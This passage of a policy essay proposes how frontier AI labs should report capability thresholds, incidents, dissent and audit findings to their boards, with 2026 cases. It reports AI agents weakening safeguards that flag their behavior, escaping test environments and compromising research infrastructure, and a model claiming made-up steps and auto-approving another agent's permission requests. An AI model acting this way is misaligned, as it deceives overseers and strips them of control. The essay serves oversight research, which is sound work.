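The most obvious finding to report is that a model has reached a capability threshold. The report should give the score, the threshold, the safeguards the policy now requires and whether they are in place. As in the invented case, staff should report when they can't rule out that a model has reached the threshold.

OpenAI has acted on this kind of evidence. On August 7, 2026, it restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments because of preliminary signs that the model "may have critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59% in the week after the restriction. Computing power used for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

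Evidence strong enough for staff to restrict a model is strong enough to send to the directors the same day. The figures also give the directors reason to ask where the computing power went. A director told that the lab had restricted its most dangerous model might have assumed that research had slowed, when most of the computing power had moved to other models.

A capability jump needs its own trigger because it may not cross any threshold. The report should compare the new score with the previous score and the forecast. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which brought a large gain in hacking ability, is an example. Maheshwari and colleagues note that it was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before staff began using it widely. A notice at the start of those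 24 hours would have reached the directors while the decision on wide internal use was still open.

### Faster AI research

Research automation deserves its own category because it affects how soon every other danger develops. The trigger can be a fixed level, like Anthropic's doubling test, as long as directors understand how significant a doubling is.

If progress doubles in speed while computing power still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold in a year to reach Anthropic's total of 81 (3 × 27). Efficiency normally triples each year, so this is three years of gains in one (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimates roughly two to three times the normal rate.

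Cotra then estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Better methods come from researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the speedup in labor has to be the square of the speedup in methods, so between 4 and 9 times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, which raises the requirement, and Cotra's final estimate is 10 times, though it is very uncertain. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times. A director who heard only that progress had "doubled" would probably imagine a much smaller change.

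A good report would therefore include how much faster the whole company is progressing, what share of the research AI does, and how much of that work people still check. AI's share can change quickly. According to The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Directors should also know that Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this figure.

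The governing body should also be told when AI starts to do a new kind of work. When asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. A success rate would not have shown this important change.

Directors can't get this information by following the news. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

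### Signs that test results can't be trusted

Every other finding depends on tests, so directors need to know when staff lose confidence in a test. A model's training data may have included the answers, or the model may detect signs that a setting is fake and behave better than it otherwise would. A test can also become too easy. If one model scores 97% and the next scores 99%, the test can't show whether the gain in ability was large.

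METR's work on publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If an evaluator that specializes in such tests is having trouble, a lab's directors should expect their own staff to have trouble too, and should worry if staff never report any.

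A report should go to the governing body when staff withdraw or seriously qualify a result that an earlier decision relied on. Anthropic's result from the edited Mythos 5 transcript would trigger a report because it weakened the reassuring explanation that the model had thought it was in a simulation. The report should list the decisions that relied on the doubtful result, so that directors can reopen them.

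### Incidents and security failures

For incidents in internal use, the lab's response is a better trigger for a report than anyone's opinion of how serious the incident was. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Even a manager who didn't consider the agents' behavior serious could hardly call that shutdown routine. Any emergency shutdown, pause or new restriction made because of a model's behavior should require a report.

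Some incidents matter even though they provoke no such response. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on October 20 that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior. The directors should hear about any such case, because a model that weakens monitoring makes later incidents harder to detect. For each incident, the report to the directors should include what access the model had, whether a monitor or a person detected the incident first, and what stopped it.

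In a security failure, unlike an incident, the danger comes from a person, or from a weakness that a person or model could exploit. The theft of a model's weights is the clearest case, and its importance is obvious without a rule. Unfixed weaknesses are easier to keep from a board. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. No harm had occurred, but any assurance based on those monitors was weaker than it had seemed. Directors should learn of a serious flaw when staff confirm it, including how long it has existed and when the lab expects to fix it.

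### Dissent and exceptions

A settled conclusion can hide considerable doubt, as Anthropic's August assessment of research acceleration shows. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version than in the public one that the speedup was below a factor of 2. Its central estimate was just under 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

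Experts outside the company then reached different conclusions from much of the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but not that they were clearly below the threshold. By November, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thought Anthropic had met its own test. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Directors don't have to settle such a dispute, but they need to know about it to decide how cautious to be while it lasts.

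The governing body should receive a report whenever anyone responsible for testing, security or safety objects in writing to a conclusion that a decision depends on. Managers should not be able to withhold the objection by calling it a minority view. The objector should also approve the summary of the objection, since managers might otherwise word it too weakly to sound worrying.

Exceptions to policy are easier to define. An exception occurs when staff skip, delay or waive a test, approval or safeguard that a rule requires. Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India would have been one. The report should name the person who allowed the exception and give the reason, which also makes people less willing to allow one casually.

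### Three levels of urgency

Some of these findings are more urgent than others. Under a three-level scheme, staff would report the most serious findings at once, without waiting for a meeting or a finished analysis. Less urgent findings would go on the agenda of the next meeting, and the rest would go in a periodic summary.

| Finding | Immediate notice | Next meeting | Periodic summary |
|---|---|---|---|
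| Capability threshold | Staff can't rule it out | A score is approaching it | All scores beside their thresholds |
| Capability jump | A dangerous ability exceeds the forecast | Another ability exceeds the forecast | All forecasts and results |
| Faster AI research | Staff can't rule out a doubling of progress | AI's share of the research doubles, or it takes on a new kind of work | Speed of progress, AI's share, human review |
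| Unreliable tests | A decision now in effect relied on the test | Staff replace or drop an important test | Tests that have become too easy |
| Incident in internal use | It harms outsiders, weakens monitoring or forces a shutdown | A model gets around another control | Counts of minor incidents |
| Security failure | Someone steals weights, or staff confirm a serious flaw | Staff fix a serious flaw | Minor flaws and repair times |
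| Dissent or exception | It concerns a pending decision or a required safeguard | Any other written objection | All exceptions, including minor ones |

The first column is deliberately short, and a finding that isn't on the list can still qualify under the "reasonable director" test. When staff can't decide between two levels of urgency, they should choose the more urgent one. They should also put planned public releases on the agenda of the next meeting, or send an immediate notice if the launch comes first, even when nobody has found anything alarming, because ChatGPT would not have matched any row of the table.

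An immediate notice can be short. At a minimum it should give the finding, how confident staff are, what they haven't tested, who disagrees and which decision it affects. For the invented model that solved 96 hacking tasks, it might look like this:

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Finding | The new model solved 48% of the hacking tasks. The last model solved 30%, and the forecast was 36% to 44%. |
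| Confidence | The true rate is probably between 41% and 55%, so staff can't rule out the 50% threshold. |
| Not tested | Attacks that take longer than a day, and several copies of the model working together. |
| Dissent | One of the four testers thinks the model has already reached the threshold because it ran out of time on 11 tasks. |
| Decision | Whether 300 engineers may start using the model on Monday. |

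A director with no technical training could read this in a minute and ask a useful question, such as why the engineers can't wait for the testers to rerun the 11 tasks. If the model solved even four of them, its score would be 50%.

Staff are most likely to leave out the third line, because people report what they found and seldom think to list what they never looked for. Such gaps can matter, as when OpenAI's monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The last line matters because directors may note a finding and move on if no decision is attached to it. If no decision is pending, the report should name who will decide what to do next.

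### Would directors get too many reports?

Drug regulators' experience suggests that urgent reports multiply until most are useless. As a rough estimate from the public record, OpenAI would have had to send five immediate notices under this scheme between late June and October 2026: for the server crash on July 4, the attack on Hugging Face, the shutdown on July 20, the evidence about Astra on August 7, and the agents that weakened its safeguards. A part-time board could manage that number.

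In November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments. The true number was probably higher, because many incidents never become public. Directors could not have given proper attention to 80 separate notices. Separate notices of the few worst cases and a running count of the others would have served them better. A sharp rise in that count should trigger an immediate notice, because otherwise the lab could use the count to hide bad news.

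Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that significant changes may be frequent and that labs might rush their reports. They mention a proposal to tie a report's length to how much the risk has grown. When little has changed, a lab could mostly reaffirm its last assessment. This approach would also work for reports to directors, as long as staff still listed any new kinds of work they had given to the models.

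The objection is partly right. If research moves twice as fast, directors who meet every quarter will have six months' worth of ordinary progress to review at each meeting, and they will probably receive more immediate notices too. A board could reduce the number of notices by raising its trigger levels, but it would then hear less just as the models became more dangerous. Meeting more often is better, although it takes more time from directors who have other jobs.

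### Would labs aim just below the triggers?

A fixed trigger gives managers a reason to choose tests, methods or training plans that keep the result slightly under it. When reasonable analyses give speedups anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, a team that wants to avoid a delay can sincerely prefer an analysis that puts the speedup below a trigger of 2. No public evidence shows that Anthropic did this, but its figure of 1.97 does little to show whether it did.

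Rules can also push work toward methods they don't cover. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal that labs agree on limits for pretraining loss and cross each one only after they have become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Lorica reports Anthropic's reply that labs would then have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. A trigger for board reports should create less of this incentive than a limit would, because nobody has to stop work. Some incentive will remain, because a report may lead directors to stop the work themselves.

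Using all three triggers makes this kind of avoidance harder. In the invented case, managers could have prevented a surprise by widening the forecast to between 36% and 50%. But that range includes the threshold, so if the rule covers forecasts as well as results, they would have had to alert the directors before training began. Zinner notes that Anthropic treated forecasts this way in its November decision about the research threshold. Managers also can't avoid a report by dividing a large gain into small steps if staff compare each result with the last one the directors saw.

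Managers could still avoid all three triggers by skipping a test or replacing a hard one with an easier one, so the scheme counts a dropped or replaced test as a finding. When staff replace a test, they should run the old and new versions on the same model at least once. If the model scores 48% on the old test and 35% on the new one, the directors can see that the score fell because the test changed.

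## How fast must a report arrive, and must it come before the decision?

Most reporting deadlines in labs' policies, AI statutes, securities rules and drug-trial rules run from the date of a finding. But a lab makes decisions on its own schedule, so a report can meet its deadline and still arrive after the decision it should have influenced. The most serious findings should reach directors within a day of discovery, and always before managers make a decision that depends on them. Staff will often have to report these findings before confirming them.

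### When the clock starts

A deadline can start when something happens, when someone at the company discovers it, or when someone judges it important.

| Rule | Deadline | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: analysis of a significantly more capable public model | Same day | Event: Anthropic releases the model |
| California SB 53: critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Discovery |
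| New York RAISE Act: critical safety incident | 72 hours | Discovery: the developer has reason to believe it happened |
| EU Code: serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Discovery |
| US drug trials: fatal or life-threatening reaction | 7 days | Discovery: the sponsor receives the information |
| US drug trials: other serious, unexpected reaction | 15 days | Judgment: the sponsor decides that it qualifies |
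| SEC: cyberattack on a public company | 4 business days | Judgment: the company decides that it is material |
| Anthropic: analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | 30 days | Judgment: Anthropic determines that it is riskier |
| Anthropic: Risk Report to the board and LTBT | "Promptly" | Judgment: two executives approve it |
| California and Illinois: staff complaints to directors | Every quarter | Calendar |

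A deadline's starting point can matter more than its length. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability on day 0, a tester notices on day 10, and a manager decides on day 40 that it matters. If the rule allows 15 days from discovery, the report is due by day 25. If the rule allows only four days but counts them from the manager's decision, the report is due by day 44, which is 19 days later.

Counting the deadline from discovery is better, but it favors a lab that doesn't look for problems, because its clock never starts. The lab also has to define discovery. If an automated monitor flags a model's behavior on Monday and a researcher reads the flag on Friday, a manager could argue for either date. A sensible rule would start the clock when any employee sees the evidence and separately limit how long the most serious flags can wait unread.

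Staff can't report an event before they know about it, but their report can say when it happened. If each report also says when the lab discovered the event and when it decided the event was important, directors can see whether the lab's monitoring or its managers caused the delay. For the false tip to the Philadelphia police, those dates would have shown how much of the two months passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed.

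### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. Anthropic was worried enough to add a new step before wide internal use, according to the model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks. For 24 hours, Anthropic kept the model out of tools that would have let the model act on the company's systems, while specialists in alignment, security and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen quick checks. Research leaders reviewed the resulting recommendation before lifting the block. Internal use began on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on April 7.

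The checks found no evidence that the model was pursuing its own goals. They did find that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without alerting a monitor, and that it sometimes claimed to have finished steps it had made up.

Anthropic later acknowledged that the 24 hours had not revealed the most worrying behaviors, which emerged only as staff used the model. In one case, an early version started a second agent and wrote a script that automatically approved that agent's permission requests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. A director who first heard about the model in April would therefore have heard mainly about problems Anthropic had already reduced, too late to restrict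 the versions that had caused them.

Directors could easily have received no scheduled report during those six weeks. If they receive a report every quarter (about 91 days) and a finding comes at a random time, they wait 91 ÷ 2 = 45.5 days on average to hear of it. The chance that a report falls within a random 42-day window is 42 ÷ 91 = 46%. So if a lab started using a model like Mythos Preview and announced it six weeks later, there would be a 54% chance that no scheduled report came in between.

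This assumes that each report is complete up to the day it arrives. If reports omit the last 30 days, as Anthropic's Risk Reports may, the average wait rises to about 76 days. A model would then have a 13% chance (12 ÷ 91) of appearing in a report within 42 days of its first use, because the report's cutoff date would have to fall in the first 12 of those days.

The actual timing was close to the worst possible. Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, the day internal use began, and the most capable model in that month's Risk Report was Claude Opus 4.6. If directors had received a report that day and another 91 days later, the second would have arrived on May 26, seven weeks after the public announcement.

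Delay also matters more as development speeds up. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. If a lab progresses at twice its normal rate, it makes three months' worth of normal progress during a 46-day delay.

Even with a short deadline, a report can arrive after the decision. If staff had been given 72 hours from the start of the Mythos Preview review to inform the directors, they could have met that deadline and still reported two days after research leaders lifted the block. A lab therefore needs a second deadline, set a fixed time before the decision, like the 21 days' notice that California's attorney general gets before a change of control at OpenAI. Staff should follow whichever deadline comes first.

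### Notice or consent?

If managers tell directors about a decision afterward, the directors can reverse it or set conditions for the next one, but they can't undo what has already happened. If managers tell them beforehand, they can object in time, but the plan goes ahead if nobody does. If the plan requires the directors' consent, it can't go ahead until they agree.

The difference between advance notice and required consent matters most when directors are busy, divided or unsure, because managers can go ahead after giving notice but must wait for consent. Requiring consent also makes the directors share responsibility for the result. But a board that had to approve every version of every model would soon approve most of them without reading the reports, so a lab should require consent only for a few decisions that are hard to reverse.

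| Decision | What directors can still change | What they should get |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Whether and when to train, the size of the run, its security, the forecast and the planned tests | Consent |
| First internal deployment | Who uses the model, which systems it can reach and how closely staff monitor it | Notice before |
| Use for AI research | Whether the model helps build its successor, and how much of its work people check | Consent |
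| Public release | Who gets access, when, and with which safeguards | Notice before, with the power to halt |

Directors have the most choice before a training run starts. Once it finishes, the model exists and someone can steal it. Large runs are also rare enough for a part-time board to consider each one.

Anthropic faced such a decision in December 2026. It had postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei may postpone the run again in January if safety and security haven't improved enough. Directors could ask him what improvements would be enough. Anthropic's policy already requires it to share its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for reducing risk, with the board and the LTBT. The directors could choose which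 goals Anthropic must meet before training begins.

Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the delay. If the rules had required reports only after alarming findings, the directors might not have heard about it. A plan to make a large decision therefore has to trigger a report, even when there has been no alarming finding.

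First internal deployment is harder to put to a vote because a lab may try many versions of a model, and staff need to use them to find their faults. Advance notice is enough if directors can ask for the model to start with fewer users and less access. Using a model for AI research should require the directors' consent because the model can influence how the lab trains and tests later ones. If the model introduces a subtle flaw into its successors, restricting it later won't remove the flaw.

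A lab can withdraw a publicly released model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo any harm the model has already done. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has paused general release of its new advanced models. While the pause lasts, directors can help set the conditions for ending it.

Amodei wants Congress to require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or starts using it internally. Such a law would make it easier to inform directors earlier, because managers could send them each assessment as soon as it was ready.

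A consent requirement also needs an exception for emergencies. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that an outside auditor could let a lab use one specific version of a model early, for example to counter another model that was already causing damage. A higher body would then confirm or revoke the permission within a fixed time. A lab could give one director the auditor's role and have the full board review that director's decision within, say, three days.

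### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30, Amodei announced a 14-day wait at Anthropic that begins when a new model finishes training. This could give directors time to consider whether to use the model for capabilities research. By comparison, the Mythos Preview review lasted one day.

A lab could use the two weeks as a reporting window. On the first day, staff would send directors the forecast and the early scores. The directors could question the testers after a week and receive corrected results on day 12. By day 14 they would approve the research use, restrict it or extend the wait. As announced, though, the wait ends after 14 days whether or not the directors act. To give them control over the decision, Anthropic would have to require their consent for the research use.

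A rule requiring a 14-day wait would also have to define when training ends. Staff used early versions of Mythos Preview late in its development. If the wait applies only to a finished model, researchers could use an almost identical earlier version before the 14 days begin. Under annawang's proposal, a lab would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version, and staff could use that version only for safety testing during a fixed wait, at first 10 days and possibly 90 later. The lab could send its directors the same dated filing.

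Anthropic's wait is looser than annawang's because it covers only research on capabilities, so staff can still use the model for other work. This is less protective, but it could give directors better information. Mythos Preview's worst behaviors appeared in ordinary use, so two weeks of limited, closely monitored work may reveal more than two weeks of tests alone.

Critics doubt that the 14-day wait will slow AI development much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that it would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days over six generations of models, even if research stopped completely during each wait. Research would continue, because researchers could use the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, allowed for this and estimated that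 the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

The six-week training delay has even less effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, directors who hear that training will start six weeks late shouldn't assume they have six more weeks to prepare for dangerous capabilities.

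All these estimates are uncertain, and they matter less for reporting than for slowing AI down. A 14-day window can help directors make one decision even if it barely changes when superintelligence arrives. The small effect on progress also weakens any argument that letting directors look first would delay a lab too much. Lifland recommends a longer wait than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, and even 60 days would give directors time to get an outside review before deciding.

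### The case against early notice

First results are often wrong. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities and rely too heavily on monitoring its written reasoning. Early figures might therefore have falsely reassured a director. They can also cause false alarms or describe a version that staff replace a week later.

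The other danger is that directors start to manage the research. A director who sees raw scores every day may begin asking for particular experiments, and researchers may test less often or avoid tests that could alarm the board. annawang raises a similar concern about a rule that would stop a lab from training a model further while one version waits for approval. Developers might respond by saving fewer versions for testing.

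Provisional reports would reduce both problems. Staff would report a serious finding within a day, mark it as provisional and name the check that could confirm or refute it. They would also set a date, no more than 14 days away, by which they had to confirm, correct or withdraw the finding. Drug sponsors already do something similar when they report a death within seven days and send a fuller report eight days later.

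Until then, directors could ask questions and put the affected decision on hold, but researchers would still choose the experiments. The hold would end on the promised date unless the directors renewed it. In the invented example, a model solved 48% of its hacking tasks just before 300 engineers were due to start using it on Monday. Staff could send a provisional notice on Friday and rerun the 11 unfinished tasks over the weekend. If they finished by Monday, the check would not delay the engineers.

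Some false alarms would cause delays. If a lab sent ten provisional notices a year and withdrew six, and each of those six held up a decision by three days, it would lose 18 days in total. That delay matters to a company racing its competitors, but it is much less serious than letting a dangerous model into its research by mistake.

The lab should keep withdrawn notices on file, because they show whether the system works. If staff withdraw nine out of ten notices, the triggers are probably too sensitive. If staff never withdraw any, they are probably waiting for certainty before telling the directors.

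## How can directors check what they are told, and keep it secret?

Even a notice that reaches directors within a day can mislead them, because the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead. Directors can check it through internal auditors, outside evaluators, direct contact with staff and their own technical knowledge. Labs have done the most to bring in outside evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in the fall of 2026 that they were giving some access. But neither company has publicly given evaluators a right to report to its directors. With every check, more people also see findings that could help attackers or move markets.

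### Why bad news weakens on the way up

A manager who reports an alarming result immediately faces delays, extra testing and awkward questions. The report may prevent an accident, but nobody gets credit for that. Many managers also own shares in the lab, and testers depend on their managers for promotion and computing power to run more tests.

Optimism can do similar damage, and it is harder to catch because the optimist isn't hiding anything. People who have spent a year building a model tend to interpret ambiguous results favorably, as the fialuridine investigators did with their patients' liver enzymes. In a small example, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cited a survey of employees about how they used a model, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative, though nothing suggests that anyone did this on purpose.

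Managers also choose the meeting's agenda, the presenter and the measurements on the slides. For example, Anthropic's managers could have shown directors only the less worrying score for Model 2.

These effects compound when a finding has to pass through several people. If each of three people passes on a worrying result 80% of the time, it reaches the directors about 51% of the time (0.8³). Adding a second route that works only 30% of the time would raise the chance to 66%, but only if the two routes fail for different reasons. If the people on both routes own the same shares and answer to the same boss, the routes will often fail together.

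### Internal audit

An internal audit team works inside a company but reports to its board, usually through the audit committee. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that labs should have one because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, and because labs did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk.

Most listed companies divide this work much as the EU's code of practice does, with internal auditors in the assurance role. A lab's safety staff, however good, can't fill that role, because they work for the chief executive and can't give directors an independent opinion of their own work.

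Schuett expected auditors to find practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether the auditors can spot bad practices. Managers are less likely to capture the auditors if only the board can hire, pay or dismiss the head of audit. A lab might also have to pay its auditors in cash, since shares would give them a financial interest in the next launch.

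*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what an audit team would do. The team could audit the models, for example by checking whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what staff think it measures. Model audits give the most direct evidence, but they require scarce experts, can delay a release and go out of date quickly. The team could also audit the systems around the models, such as access controls and monitoring, or the lab's governance, including whether warnings reach the people who decide.

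Governance audits cost the least and stay valid the longest, but they can mislead when done alone. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but failed to patch a known flaw that hackers then exploited.

An audit of systems might have caught the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. It might also have caught a gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic did not notice that gap for 11 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Finding such gaps may not require an AI researcher, since an auditor with a list of the controls can check that each one is running wherever it should be.

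An auditor could test the reporting system by sampling the recorded findings that staff chose not to send to the board. Suppose there are 200 such findings from one quarter, and staff should have reported ten of them. A random sample of 30 has an 81% chance of including at least one of the ten. If staff should have reported only one, the chance of including it is 15%. Sampling will therefore usually detect repeated failures to report but miss a single one, so the auditor should read every finding about a dangerous ability.

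Companies usually audit their riskiest areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues note that a major AI model came out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would miss about three models. They suggest auditing those areas every three or six months after a serious incident, an unexpected gain in capability or the crossing of a threshold. Software could check some controls continuously, though it would be expensive to set up.

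A quick one-off review takes six to eight weeks. One begun on the day Anthropic started using Mythos Preview internally might have finished two weeks after the public announcement. Auditors are too slow to assess most models before a decision, but they can tell directors whether to trust the people who assess those models.

Audits also take up staff time with interviews, document requests and follow-up meetings, which pull researchers away from safety work as well as product work. The security risk depends on what the auditors see. Policies and organization charts are fairly harmless, while code, logs and test results could be very useful to a thief. Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists and can keep the most sensitive material from them. In one early review of Anthropic, METR did not inspect the underlying evidence. It relied mainly on the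 company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions, which protected Anthropic's secrets but meant METR had to trust the answers.

No frontier lab is publicly known to have an internal audit team that checks the lab's handling of catastrophic AI risks and reports to the board. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at the labs went beyond narrow technical subjects. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, has an internal audit team, as most large listed companies do, but such teams mainly check accounts, computer systems and legal compliance.

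AI auditors would also lack settled standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could verify. An auditor could still check whether the lab ran the tests it promised, but would find it harder to judge whether a model that passes them is safe.

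### METR's staff at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks.

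The publication rules have improved. Anthropic has given up its veto and can now require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR's study of research acceleration shows how much even a cooperative company may redact. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 people there and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, Bot Mutiny reports. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some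 redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to give it the unredacted report or the missing information. White admitted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

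The worry about helping other developers doesn't apply to Anthropic's own directors, who may be almost the only people outside management able to compare METR's conclusions with the evidence. They should receive METR's full reports at the same time as managers.

Anthropic's public terms don't appear to give METR a right to take findings straight to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The trustees can request an external review of a Risk Report, and any director can read what METR publishes, but there is no announced way for a METR researcher to report an alarming finding promptly to an outside director. Anthropic could fix this by naming one director and one trustee whom METR may call without telling Anthropic's managers.

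METR has shown that it will criticize Anthropic. In May 2026 it reviewed the company's claim, in the February Risk Report, that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the claim but criticized the argument for it. It said that Anthropic's employee survey was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, and that it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

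For more than two months, a director who had read only the Risk Report would have known the correct conclusion but not that the argument for it was weak. This mattered for later decisions, because Anthropic would have needed a better argument once its models became more capable.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably bar METR from evaluating Anthropic. METR also has a small staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

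The May review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly to be useful. METR also doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But Gyges is right about METR's limited authority, because it can't stop a training run, however alarming its findings. Anthropic's directors can stop one, but they don't have 11 weeks to study the evidence. This is the main reason to connect METR with the directors.

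### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, describes a more limited pilot in which four organizations work in a secure environment at OpenAI, each on an agreed subject.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
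| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. It can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable when publication would help an attacker, but directors should not have to wait for the fix before they are told about the problem.

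*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects readers from rumors, but it lets managers keep an employee's warning out of a public report. A report to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) should include such warnings, marked as unconfirmed.

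NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the company's critics, many of whom think the program falls far short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down.

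By early December OpenAI and Apollo disagreed about the scope of the assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had limited it to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had listed four areas, including whether models misbehave when OpenAI's own staff use them, so the limit Meinke described would be a large reduction.

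The SSC would be a natural body to settle this dispute, since Apollo is checking the work of the managers who decide what it may see. OpenAI has a procedure for resolving disputes with assessors, but there is no public sign that the procedure involves the SSC or that any of the four assessors may report to the SSC directly. The SSC could ask each assessor for a private briefing, and its first question should be what evidence OpenAI refused to provide.

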